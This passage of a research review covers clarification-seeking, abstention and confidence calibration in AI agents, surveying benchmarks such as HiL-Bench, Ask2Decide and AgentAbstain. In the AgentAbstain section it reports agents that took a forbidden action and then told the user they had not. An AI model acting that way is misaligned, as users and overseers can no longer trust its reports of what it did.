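Part of the rise since spring probably comes from a change in how Scale runs or scores the test, because Claude Opus 4.6's score also rose, from 24% to 38.3%. Even so, the best current score is about twice that of Opus 4.6. The spring models solved 75% to 89% of all tasks with full information, so the current leaders may have closed most of the gap, but the page doesn't list their full-information scores.

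### Why everyday coding tools stayed silent

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and standing instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that programmers use every day. With default settings, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user questions but seldom used it. Some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code, which is when many of the gaps appear.

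The researchers then added a separate question tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 in response to forceful wording, such as a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. Its instructions had allowed it to skip a question if it could make such an inference, and it did so too often. The rule raised its success by 22% in relative terms.

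These instructions suit a test in which every task has several gaps. With a complete request, the same warning could lead the assistant to ask many needless questions. HiL-Bench contains no complete requests, so it cannot test for this.

### Noticing that something is missing

For a question to succeed, the agent must notice a gap, choose what to ask and use the answer. HiL-Bench's success rate combines these three abilities, but other benchmarks measure them separately.

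*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding agents notice missing details, using 500 bug reports from real software projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, leaving out most of the code and error messages. Agents received either the full or the shortened version and could ask questions. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needless questions on 8% of the full ones. These rates fell to 18% and 3% when it was told that questions were critical to success.

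Claude Sonnet 3.5 could also tell the shortened reports from the full ones fairly well when told to check for missing information, but the other four models could not do so reliably. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the instructions. When most strongly encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 94% of the shortened reports and 93% of the full ones. All these models are now old. The test looked only at an agent's first three turns, so an agent that spent those turns studying the code before asking would seem not to have noticed the missing information.

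The tendency to ask too little grows as a conversation goes on. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 dialogues, made by writing unclear requests and continuing each one with six types of simulated user. One type answers precisely, while the others refuse to answer, are vague, change the subject, contradict themselves or state something false. After each reply, the model has to either ask another question or give a final answer. All ten models tended to answer too early, and their choices got worse in longer dialogues. In troubleshooting, a model might therefore accept a vague reply late in the conversation that it would have questioned at the start.

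Some agents can also search instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 web research questions, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguous steps each. For example, a step might give a description that fits several films. Agents that searched and then asked a simulated user got 93.4% of ambiguous steps right on average. Those that guessed directly got 56.5% right, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing got 51.9%.

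The first figure is unsurprising because the user's clue was written to settle the ambiguity. The comparison doesn't show that repeated searching lowered accuracy, since the agents chose their own approach and may have searched more on harder steps. But if several searches keep finding different candidates, that suggests the missing fact isn't on the web.

Agents noticed false statements in a question more easily than ambiguous ones, because search results contradicted the false statements. An ambiguous description creates no such conflict, so an agent can follow one plausible reading to the end. It can just as easily accept a log line containing "after 30" without noticing that the unit is missing.

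### Choosing the question that matters

An agent that notices a missing detail still has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. The model receives a list of possible questions and has to pick one whose answer makes the problem solvable. In a simple example, the task is to say how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, so the model should ask how many she had at first.

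The best models of the time chose the right question in more than 90% of school mathematics problems. The best result was 50% in logic puzzles and 47% in puzzles about stacking blocks. Difficulty solving the underlying problems doesn't fully explain the lower scores. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve when given the missing fact, its accuracy at choosing the question hardly changed.

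They also tested whether models could tell complete problems from incomplete ones. In the logic and block puzzles, this skill correlated only very weakly with skill at naming the missing fact (0.09 and 0.11). An assistant can therefore realise that it needs more information about the nightly job and still ask for something useless, such as the operating system version.

Real requests rarely come with a list of questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test, Ask2Decide, with 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning staff. The agent receives a request and some records. A simulated staff member knows facts that the records omit or get wrong, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00 today instead of 11:40.

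For each hidden fact, a program calculates how much the agent could lose by not knowing it. The program considers two situations, one where the fact holds and one where it doesn't, and finds the plan with the best result in the worse situation. It then measures how far that plan could fall short of the best possible result. The value of information in the nightly job is calculated similarly, but by averaging over the possible causes instead of considering the worst outcome.

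The value of a missing detail also depends on what the agent already knows. On a scale where 1 stands for a plan that cannot work, the 10:00 deadline has a value of 0.353 when the agent has only the records, but 0.007 once it knows the other hidden facts. In the nightly job, by contrast, the port test became more valuable after the assistant checked the setting.

Many of the facts that change the best plan have a "twin" that sounds equally important but doesn't change it, such as an earlier deadline for a vehicle that would be back in time anyway. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small difference disappeared in the 17 large tasks where the program could find the best plan. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the facts that changed the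 plan.

The simulated staff answered only questions about a specific vehicle, person or other item. Asking "Are there any other constraints?" got no information, although a helpful colleague might have mentioned the deadline. HiL-Bench rejects broad questions too. Both tests therefore leave out some of the easiest questions to ask in troubleshooting, such as "Did anything change yesterday?"

### Using the answer

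In another part of Ambig-SWE, agents had to ask about every shortened report. Their success rose by up to 74% compared with runs without questions, but stayed below the level they reached with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered up to 80% of that level, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 61%, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

Some of the shortfall comes from details the agents never asked about, but some agents also ignored what they learned. In about 19% of the reports, the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files needed changing, but it tended to search the code for them anyway. It solved 40.2% of these reports and 47.6% of the others.

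In Ask2Decide, models used the hidden facts well when they had them. Between 5% and 28% of their first plans were unworkable when they were given every hidden fact at the start, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask.

| Benchmark | Noticing a gap | Choosing the question | Using the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Blockers resolved, which also requires a precise question | Share of questions that were relevant | Tasks solved, which also requires the other two abilities |
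| Ambig-SWE | Questions about shortened and full reports | Information gained from the questions | Success compared with the full report |
| QuestBench | Separate test with complete and incomplete problems | Choice from a list | Not tested |
| ClarifyMT-Bench | Choice between asking and answering | Not part of the main score | Not tested |
| Ask2Decide | Not tested separately | Important facts compared with their twins | Plans with all the facts supplied |
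| DiscoBench | Questions at ambiguous and clear steps | Share of questions that led to progress | Final answers |

In most of the older results, agents were weakest at noticing that a detail was missing. In DiscoBench, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, although nearly 90% of those questions led to progress. The newest results suggest that choosing what to ask about is now at least as difficult. GPT-6.1 Sol solves 62.3% of HiL-Bench tasks, yet its first plan was unworkable in 58% of Ask2Decide tasks. This is likely because a HiL-Bench agent runs into many of the gaps as it works, whereas Ask2Decide's outdated records look complete. The agent has to work out which facts could change its plan and ask about them, even when nothing looks wrong. It is also hard to use a drop in confidence to trigger these questions, because the agent may see no reason to doubt the records.

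### When an assumption is better than a question

HiL-Bench can make asking look better than it is in ordinary work. Its rules exclude missing details that an experienced developer could guess, such as retrying three times after a failure. The simulated colleague also has every answer, and asking it doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

In Ambig-SWE, DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the code that a real user reporting a bug often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked how the software should behave, which is easier for a user to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions per report, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, and obtained almost as much information.

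If the assistant can make a reasonable guess, it should compare the cost of asking with the cost of being wrong. An assumption is better if:

P(wrong) × cost of correcting it < cost of asking

Suppose the user wants the nightly job to retry after a timeout but doesn't say how often, and three retries would suit 80% of users. A question costs the user 2 minutes, including the interruption, and changing the number later costs 3. The assumption then costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 minutes on average, so the assistant should go ahead and state what it has assumed:

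> "I've set the job to retry three times. Tell me if you'd like a different number."

If the wrong number of retries could leave duplicate sales in the database that take an hour to remove, the assumption would add 12 minutes of work on average, so the assistant should ask first. The message matters in both cases because a user can't correct an assumption they haven't noticed.

Proposing a plan can also reveal facts that the assistant didn't think to ask about. In Ask2Decide, the simulated staff could reject a plan, and the agent could then revise it up to twice. On the eight easiest tasks, this reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's average loss from 0.53 to 0.01. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing in advance, but its average loss over all tasks still fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

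This approach has limits. On the 17 large tasks, all four models still had an average loss of at least 0.77 after their revisions. It also works only if someone can spot a bad plan before it does harm, and a wrong fix for the nightly job might go unnoticed until the next night. People may also object without explaining why. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the staff, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If someone rejects a proposal with only "that won't work", the assistant should ask why before it proposes another.

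### Faults whose cause nobody knows

In all these benchmarks, the simulated user can supply the missing fact. People can also supply some of the details missing in troubleshooting. The user knows whether they typed "30" or "30s", and the person responsible for the job can decide whether it should wait for a busy database. The findings about missed gaps and badly chosen questions probably apply to such details.

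Users who ask for help with a fault don't know its cause, so the assistant can't simply ask them for it as it would for a missing detail in a coding task. It has to ask for observations, each of which may only make some causes more or less likely, and then decide whether it has enough evidence to act. Models that make good use of an exact answer from the colleague in HiL-Bench may do worse with an uncertain one, such as "I think the port was open".

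The scoring doesn't transfer well to troubleshooting either. HiL-Bench counts a question as irrelevant if it doesn't identify a blocker, but a diagnostic question can be most useful when it rules out a cause. The port test in the nightly job, for example, saved the most time by ruling out the firewall, yet a question about a healthy firewall would lower the assistant's precision under HiL-Bench. Developers who train models to ask questions should therefore be careful about using such a score for diagnosis. Ask2Decide's approach suits troubleshooting better because it values a fact by its effect on the decision.

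A request can have no missing details and still ask for the wrong fix. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 8,000 questions based on misconceptions. In one, someone wants to thicken frosting that slides off their cupcakes, but it slides because the cupcakes haven't cooled enough. Similarly, a user might ask how to raise the nightly job's timeout to 60 seconds when a firewall is blocking the job. An assistant that looks only for missing details would follow this request, but no timeout would be long enough to get the job through.

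## Whether stated confidence reflects missing evidence

An assistant troubleshooting a fault has to judge when it has enough observations to name the cause. Its stated confidence should stay low while the evidence fits several causes and rise once a test has ruled some of them out. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs know when they have enough information to answer?* (2026), a short post from a research group at Harvard, examines whether a model can recognise what a prompt leaves out and ask for it. The post introduces a larger study, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

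### Counting the missing facts

In most of these problems, the researchers hid between one and four facts that the answer depends on. At each turn, the model could request one fact or answer. The number of missing facts, k, is the smallest number of facts that is always enough to determine the answer. In the nightly job, k is 2 because the unit check and the port test together always identify the cause. If the unit turns out to be wrong, one check is enough, but nobody can know that in advance.

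Huang and colleagues separately scored whether the model's final answer was right and whether the facts it had collected left only one possible answer. They call the second measure final sufficiency. One set of biology tasks shows why this measure is needed. The model had to work out whether a particular gene would end up active, with four facts missing.

| Model | Facts requested | Had enough facts | Answered correctly |
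|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.5 | 6.0% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.9 | 4.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.8 | 0.0% | 48.5% |

The bottom three models were right about half the time, as they would have been by random guessing. An accuracy score alone would not show that they had almost never collected enough information to answer.

When asked how many facts were missing from the incomplete logic problems, models answered "none" in only 0.6% of cases. But they gave the right number less than half the time when two or more were missing. With two missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

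Picking out the missing facts was harder still. No model chose exactly the right set in more than 40% of logic problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many to choose helped only a little. They could solve these problems when given the facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask.

In the same study, general remarks such as "need more information" in a model's reasoning before its first question had almost no relationship with whether it ended up with enough facts. Models did better when the facts they considered asking about were the ones they needed. An assistant may therefore say it is unsure about the nightly job without recognizing that the port test would help.

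A poor first question did little harm if the second was useful. In the logic problems, the two groups differed by at most 5 percentage points in final sufficiency for 12 of 14 models. Spreading the same number of questions over more turns usually worked better than asking them together, since each answer could guide the next question. But the study assumes that all questions take equal effort, and a user who needs ten minutes to reach the server may prefer to do two tests in one visit.

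### Two reasons to be unsure

If an assistant gives the misread unit a 45% probability, that figure alone doesn't show whether the assistant lacks knowledge of the program or evidence about the fault. It may not know whether this program reads a bare 30 as milliseconds, which it could learn from the manual. Or it may know the program thoroughly and still be unsure because the log line fits all three causes, in which case only new evidence will help.

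*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) makes a similar distinction with two scores. Before each action, the model rates from 0 to 1 how much the user's request leaves open. A score of 0 means the request has one correct interpretation, 0.5 that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 that critical details are missing. If the score is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask for clarification. Otherwise it acts and gives a second score, its confidence that the action will help. For example, the model should ask a question if someone requests "a shirt", but search carefully if they describe a rare shirt exactly.

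The test used online shopping and simulated household tasks, with details removed from half of the requests. In the baselines, the model gave a single confidence score, and one baseline also kept earlier scores in the model's history. The table averages the results for five models. F1 combines precision and recall as in HiL-Bench, but here it measures whether the agent asked about the incomplete requests and did not ask about the complete ones. The last row shows what an agent would score by asking about every request.

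| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: right decision | Household: F1 | Household: right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in the history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The separate score improved both sets of results, but only the household results are good evidence that it can guide questions. In shopping, the agents decided no better than a coin toss, and GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests.

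The extra score also seemed to distract the models. With it, the average success rate across all benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest baseline. On tasks involving copies of real websites, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

For troubleshooting, scoring how ambiguous the request is isn't enough. "Make the nightly job work again" is a clear request, so it should score close to 0, even though the evidence doesn't show why the job is failing. The assistant would need a second score for how uncertain the cause is given the evidence, and a high score there should lead to a diagnostic test instead of a question about what the user wants.

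### Pairs of tasks where one calls for restraint

An assistant can also show doubt by not going ahead with a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but one contains a reason not to go ahead. In one example, the agent has to write a briefing from a document that should be the approved 2024 version. The document is listed as 2024 in the file's data but as 2025 in the official register. The agent should refuse or ask for clarification instead of writing the briefing.

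An agent earns credit for a pair of tasks only if it acts in one and holds back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can score at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, while the average for all 17 models was 45.7%. These models have stronger successors, so the scores may now be out of date.

On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Being good at one didn't make a model better at the other. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, correctly handled 91.7% of the action tasks and 43.6% of the restraint tasks.

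Conflicting evidence was the hardest reason to act on, with an average paired score of 28%, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool. A missing tool is easy to notice because the agent can't do the work without it, whereas an agent that finds two conflicting records can choose one and carry on. In tasks where the reason appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

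Models were about as likely to hold back from actions that changed something as from writing a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An assistant for the nightly job could make a similar mistake by rerunning the job before asking whether a second run would duplicate the sales. In 2.6% of the tasks that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user it had not.

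### Scoring honest probabilities

Holding back or going ahead is a yes-or-no decision, so an evaluator can learn little from it about whether 45% was the right figure. To judge the figure, the evaluator needs a scoring rule, which compares stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. A rule is proper if stating honest probabilities gives the best expected score.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For each cause, the evaluator takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the actual cause and 0 for the others. The score is the sum of the squared differences, and lower is better. The table compares an honest statement about the nightly job with a claim that cause A is certain.

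| Real cause | Probability | Stating 45%, 35% and 20% | Stating 100% for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: setting read in milliseconds | 45% | 0.55² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.465 | 0 |
| B: firewall block | 35% | 0.45² + 0.65² + 0.20² = 0.665 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| C: overloaded database | 20% | 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.80² = 0.965 | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| Expected score | | 0.635 | 1.10 |

The expected score weights each row's score by its probability. The honest statement has an expected score of 0.45 × 0.465 + 0.35 × 0.665 + 0.20 × 0.965 = 0.635, and the claim of certainty has one of 0.55 × 2 = 1.10. Even giving each cause a probability of one third would score 0.667, which is better than false certainty.

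A little algebra shows that no other statement can beat the honest one. Let p stand for the true probabilities and q for the stated ones. If cause i is the real one, the score is Σq² − 2qᵢ + 1, where Σ means the sum over all causes. Averaging over the causes gives Σq² − 2Σpq + 1, which can be rearranged as:

expected score = (1 − Σp²) + Σ(q − p)²

The second part penalizes stating anything other than the true probabilities, and it is zero only when q equals p. The uncalibrated weights in Marozzo and Liò's system would usually incur some of this penalty. The first part depends only on how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. For the nightly job it is 1 − (0.2025 + 0.1225 + 0.04) = 0.635, and better calibration can't reduce it.

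New evidence can lower the expected score. A reliable port test has a 35% chance of identifying the firewall as the cause, which would bring the expected score to 0. If the test rules the firewall out, the two remaining causes have probabilities of 69% and 31%, and the expected score is 0.426. The average expected score after the test is 0.65 × 0.426 = 0.277, less than half of what it was before.

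Some natural-looking scoring rules encourage false certainty. If the evaluator added up the differences without squaring them, the claim that A is certain would score better than the honest statement, with an expected score of 1.10 rather than 1.27. Counting only whether the top cause is right gives both statements the same score, so it does not reward an assistant for admitting doubt.

### What moves a model's confidence

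Recent models can still be badly overconfident when they work as agents. In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1's stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the task and method.

This kind of error discourages testing. Suppose a wrong correction to the nightly job's setting wastes 25 minutes, as in the earlier example of a stuck job, and checking the unit means waiting ten minutes for a colleague. If the assistant puts the probability of a misread unit at 90%, the check seems to save only 0.10 × 25 = 2.5 minutes, so the assistant skips it. If the true probability is 45%, the check would save 0.55 × 25 = 13.75 minutes for a ten-minute wait, so skipping it loses 3.75 minutes on average.

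*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a more direct test of whether confidence responds to missing evidence. In the task, a person describes a puzzle piece and a model has to pick it out from 24. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 estimated the probability that the person meant each piece. The models' uncertainty rose as the descriptions became vaguer. But when other pieces also fitted the description, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the stated uncertainty barely changed.

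The log line in the nightly job is like a clear description in the puzzle task that fits several pieces. If models behave similarly in troubleshooting, an assistant may sound doubtful when a user writes vaguely and confident when a precise error message fits three causes. Asking it to state a probability for each cause would still be better than relying on the model's internal word probabilities. In the puzzle task, the internal probabilities averaged 97%, but the model was right 53% of the time. Their average calibration error was 44 percentage points, compared with 15 for the probabilities the model stated separately.

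Reasoning at length doesn't necessarily make a model's stated confidence more informative. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a reasoning model's confidence before it starts thinking, which concerns whether it can solve the question, from its confidence afterwards, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. An assistant that reports the first as if it were the second ignores what it learned while reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that models that work with images and text often stated nearly the same confidence when researchers replaced their answer with another. Training them for calibration reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

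*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that such training also made most of a model's remaining errors low-confidence, without reducing its reasoning accuracy.

Even when an assistant's confidence is well calibrated, it may not show which answers are wrong. An assistant that is right about 75% of faults and says "75%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell from that figure which diagnoses to doubt. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would score 0.5. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models usually score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. A model in that range that is wrong 25% of the time would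 have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%.

### What people infer from wording and length

Even a well-calibrated assistant has to communicate its doubt to the user. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who saw only the models' ordinary explanations did this less well, with AUCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

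People trusted answers that began "I am not sure" less than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and trusted those that began "I am sure" most. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that adds three paragraphs about how timeouts work may therefore make its guess about the nightly job more convincing without giving the user better grounds to believe it.

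When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because when they recognised a doubtful answer, they mostly lacked the knowledge to find a better one. A user who learns that the diagnosis is doubtful similarly needs a test to run or someone to call.

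An assistant also has to hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong. In a second part of the puzzle study, 210 people watched recorded exchanges and judged whether the model had chosen the right piece. With the model's usual messages, they accepted 78% of wrong choices. When the researchers added to the messages a precise description of the piece and doubt about choices they knew to be wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

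A real assistant can't identify which of its answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. A precise description of how the assistant interpreted the user's information may be easier to get right. An assistant that says "I read your 30 as 30 seconds" gives the user something to correct, even if the model has no uncertainty about that reading.

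Offering a second answer has limits too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from questions the model got right. People did not improve significantly on the ones it got wrong, so the second answer did little to help them catch mistakes.

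Seeing an AI's probabilities may help people resist its wrong answers. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw explanations from a language model. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on the AI largely when it was wrong.

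Some people may commit to an answer just because an AI is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who had no AI declined to answer 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. When participants could consult an AI, they almost never declined. If the evidence doesn't settle the cause of a fault, the assistant should say so, because the user may not consider that possibility.

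### When a number helps the user

The assistant can state its confidence in words instead of a percentage when any reasonable probability would lead to the same next step. In the nightly job, the user should correct the setting before changing the firewall unless a firewall block is more than four times as likely as a misread unit. "Start with the setting, though I'm not certain it's the cause" leads the user to the same step as "45%", without suggesting precision the assistant may not have.

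A number is more useful when the user has to weigh it against a cost that the assistant doesn't know. One such cost is the time of the administrator from the earlier example, who could fix any of the causes in 30 minutes. If correcting the setting has failed and b is the probability of a firewall block, trying the firewall repair and calling the administrator only if it fails takes:

20 + (1 − b) × 30 minutes

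Trying the firewall first takes less than 30 minutes on average only if b is above 67%. The nightly job's 64% is slightly too low. At 80%, the average would be 26 minutes. "Probably the firewall" describes both 64% and 80%. If the administrator needed 25 minutes instead, the threshold would rise to 80%. The user may be the only one who knows how quickly the administrator works.

The assistant should give a numerical confidence estimate only if it is well calibrated on similar faults. Otherwise, it can ask how long the administrator would take and recommend a step, while making clear that the estimate is rough.

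Neither a percentage nor "probably" tells the user what evidence is missing. A short sentence can do that:

> "The setting is my best guess, but a firewall block would produce the same line. Trying the port from the job's server would show whether the firewall is the problem."

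## Training models to ask questions that change the outcome

An assistant may propose a fix even when it could name a test that would distinguish between the remaining possible causes. One likely reason is how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of reply they prefer.

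Suppose a rater compares two replies to the user whose nightly job failed. One suggests changing 30 to 30s, which has a 45% chance of working. The other asks for the port test, which can't repair anything by itself. The fix looks more helpful to a rater who sees only these replies, because the 2.75 minutes that the port test saves on average come in later turns.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues proposed this explanation in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) after studying GPT-4, then among the strongest models. They used a language model to label 600 requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it classed more than 23% as missing something important. GPT-4 answered most such requests directly.

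The researchers then simulated people who wanted film recommendations and had up to four requirements but didn't mention all of them. Conversations that began with a few questions produced no recommendations in the first turn but better ones in the second, especially when the user had mentioned at most one requirement. GPT-4 usually didn't ask useful questions on its own, but telling it to ask about important factors only if the user had left them out was enough to improve its recommendations for these requests.

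The simulated users answered every question, but real users might not. Herlihy and colleagues also didn't test how raters judge questions, so the link to single-reply ratings is still a conjecture.

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". An earlier edition, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also included an instruction to state their assumptions.

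According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both matter in troubleshooting, since the user with the nightly job may be wrong about the 30 seconds and may not realise that the assistant can't see the firewall. But OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, so its models may not behave this way yet.

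Telling a model to ask questions "as appropriate" leaves it with the difficult task of judging when a question is appropriate. To train a model to ask questions, developers need a numerical score for how useful each question was.

### The value of a certain answer

One such number is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most that it is worth paying to learn something for certain before making a decision. For repairs, it is:

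EVPI = expected cost of the best plan without the answer − expected cost when the answer is known first

On average, knowing the cause of the nightly job's failure would save 24 − 17.25 = 6.75 minutes (the EVPI), and no series of questions can save more than that.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied this idea to technical forums. In their example, someone asks for help with a setting on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking which version they have is useful and easy to answer. Asking about their wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether they run one exact version may produce only a "no". The researchers scored each question as follows:

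value of a question = the sum, over possible answers, of P(answer) × usefulness of the post with that answer added

Researchers collected 77,097 forum posts, each with a question that another user had asked and the post author's answer. For a new post, the software found the ten most similar posts in the collection and used their questions and answers as candidates. One neural network estimated how likely each answer was, and another estimated how much that answer would improve the post.

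Experts in system administration then chose the best questions for 500 posts. The software's first choice was among them 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar network that didn't calculate the expected value and 17.5% for random choice. However, the candidate questions included the one someone had asked about the post. When that question was excluded, the neural networks' results didn't differ significantly.

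The score leaves out the post's value before the question and the time and effort of asking. The post's initial value is the same for every question about it, so leaving it out doesn't change how the questions rank. But the score can't show whether any question is worth asking. It also measures how complete the post becomes, not whether anyone solves the problem.

### Learning which missing facts matter

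Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, tied the value of a question more closely to the result. They trained a model called CLARITI to ask about incomplete bug reports before a separate coding agent starts work. The reports come from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works.

The researchers sorted the missing information in 112 poor reports into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 reports, leaving out different categories each time. In a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

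To find out which categories mattered most, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In an invented example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the software version, 30% with only the message, 24% with only the version and 40% with both. The message adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 13. The version adds 4 or 10 points, so its credit is 7. The two credits add up to the full gain of 20 points.

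Error information had the strongest association with success in the real data (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the repair (0.098). Expected behaviour scored 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the facts people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most. But their text and table disagree about which was missing from 65% of the poor reports, the expected behaviour or the error information. If the table is right, the information most often left out was also the most important.

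A question about an important fact is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers had GPT-5 and a smaller model write questions about the shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy or observe, such as an error trace, a version number or the output of a command. A typical unanswerable question was "What is the middleware execution order?"

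This definition works for details that someone has already written down, but less well for diagnostics, because a user can often produce an answer that no report contains. The port test would count as unanswerable unless the original report included its result.

### CLARITI's reward and results

CLARITI has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, which makes it small by current standards. It first learned from 3,000 examples of incomplete reports with suitable questions. In a second stage of training, it wrote questions for other reports and received a reward for each set. The reward is the average of four scores:

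- Non-redundancy: the share of questions whose answers are not already in the shortened report.
- Diversity: the share of questions that don't closely resemble others, including questions about different reports.
- Answerability: the share of questions that the full report answers.
- Relevance: the average importance of the categories the questions ask about, based on the Shapley values.

The order of the scores matters because a set of questions that does badly on one gets nothing for that score or any later one. Without this rule, the model could earn a high answerability score by asking for facts the user had already given. The researchers didn't reward successful repairs directly because that would have meant running the coding agent for up to 30 steps on every set of questions.

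The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 reports from projects that were not in its training data. GPT-5 played the user and answered its questions from the full report.

| Questions from | Reports solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, first stage of training only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, no reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
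| CLARITI, no reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
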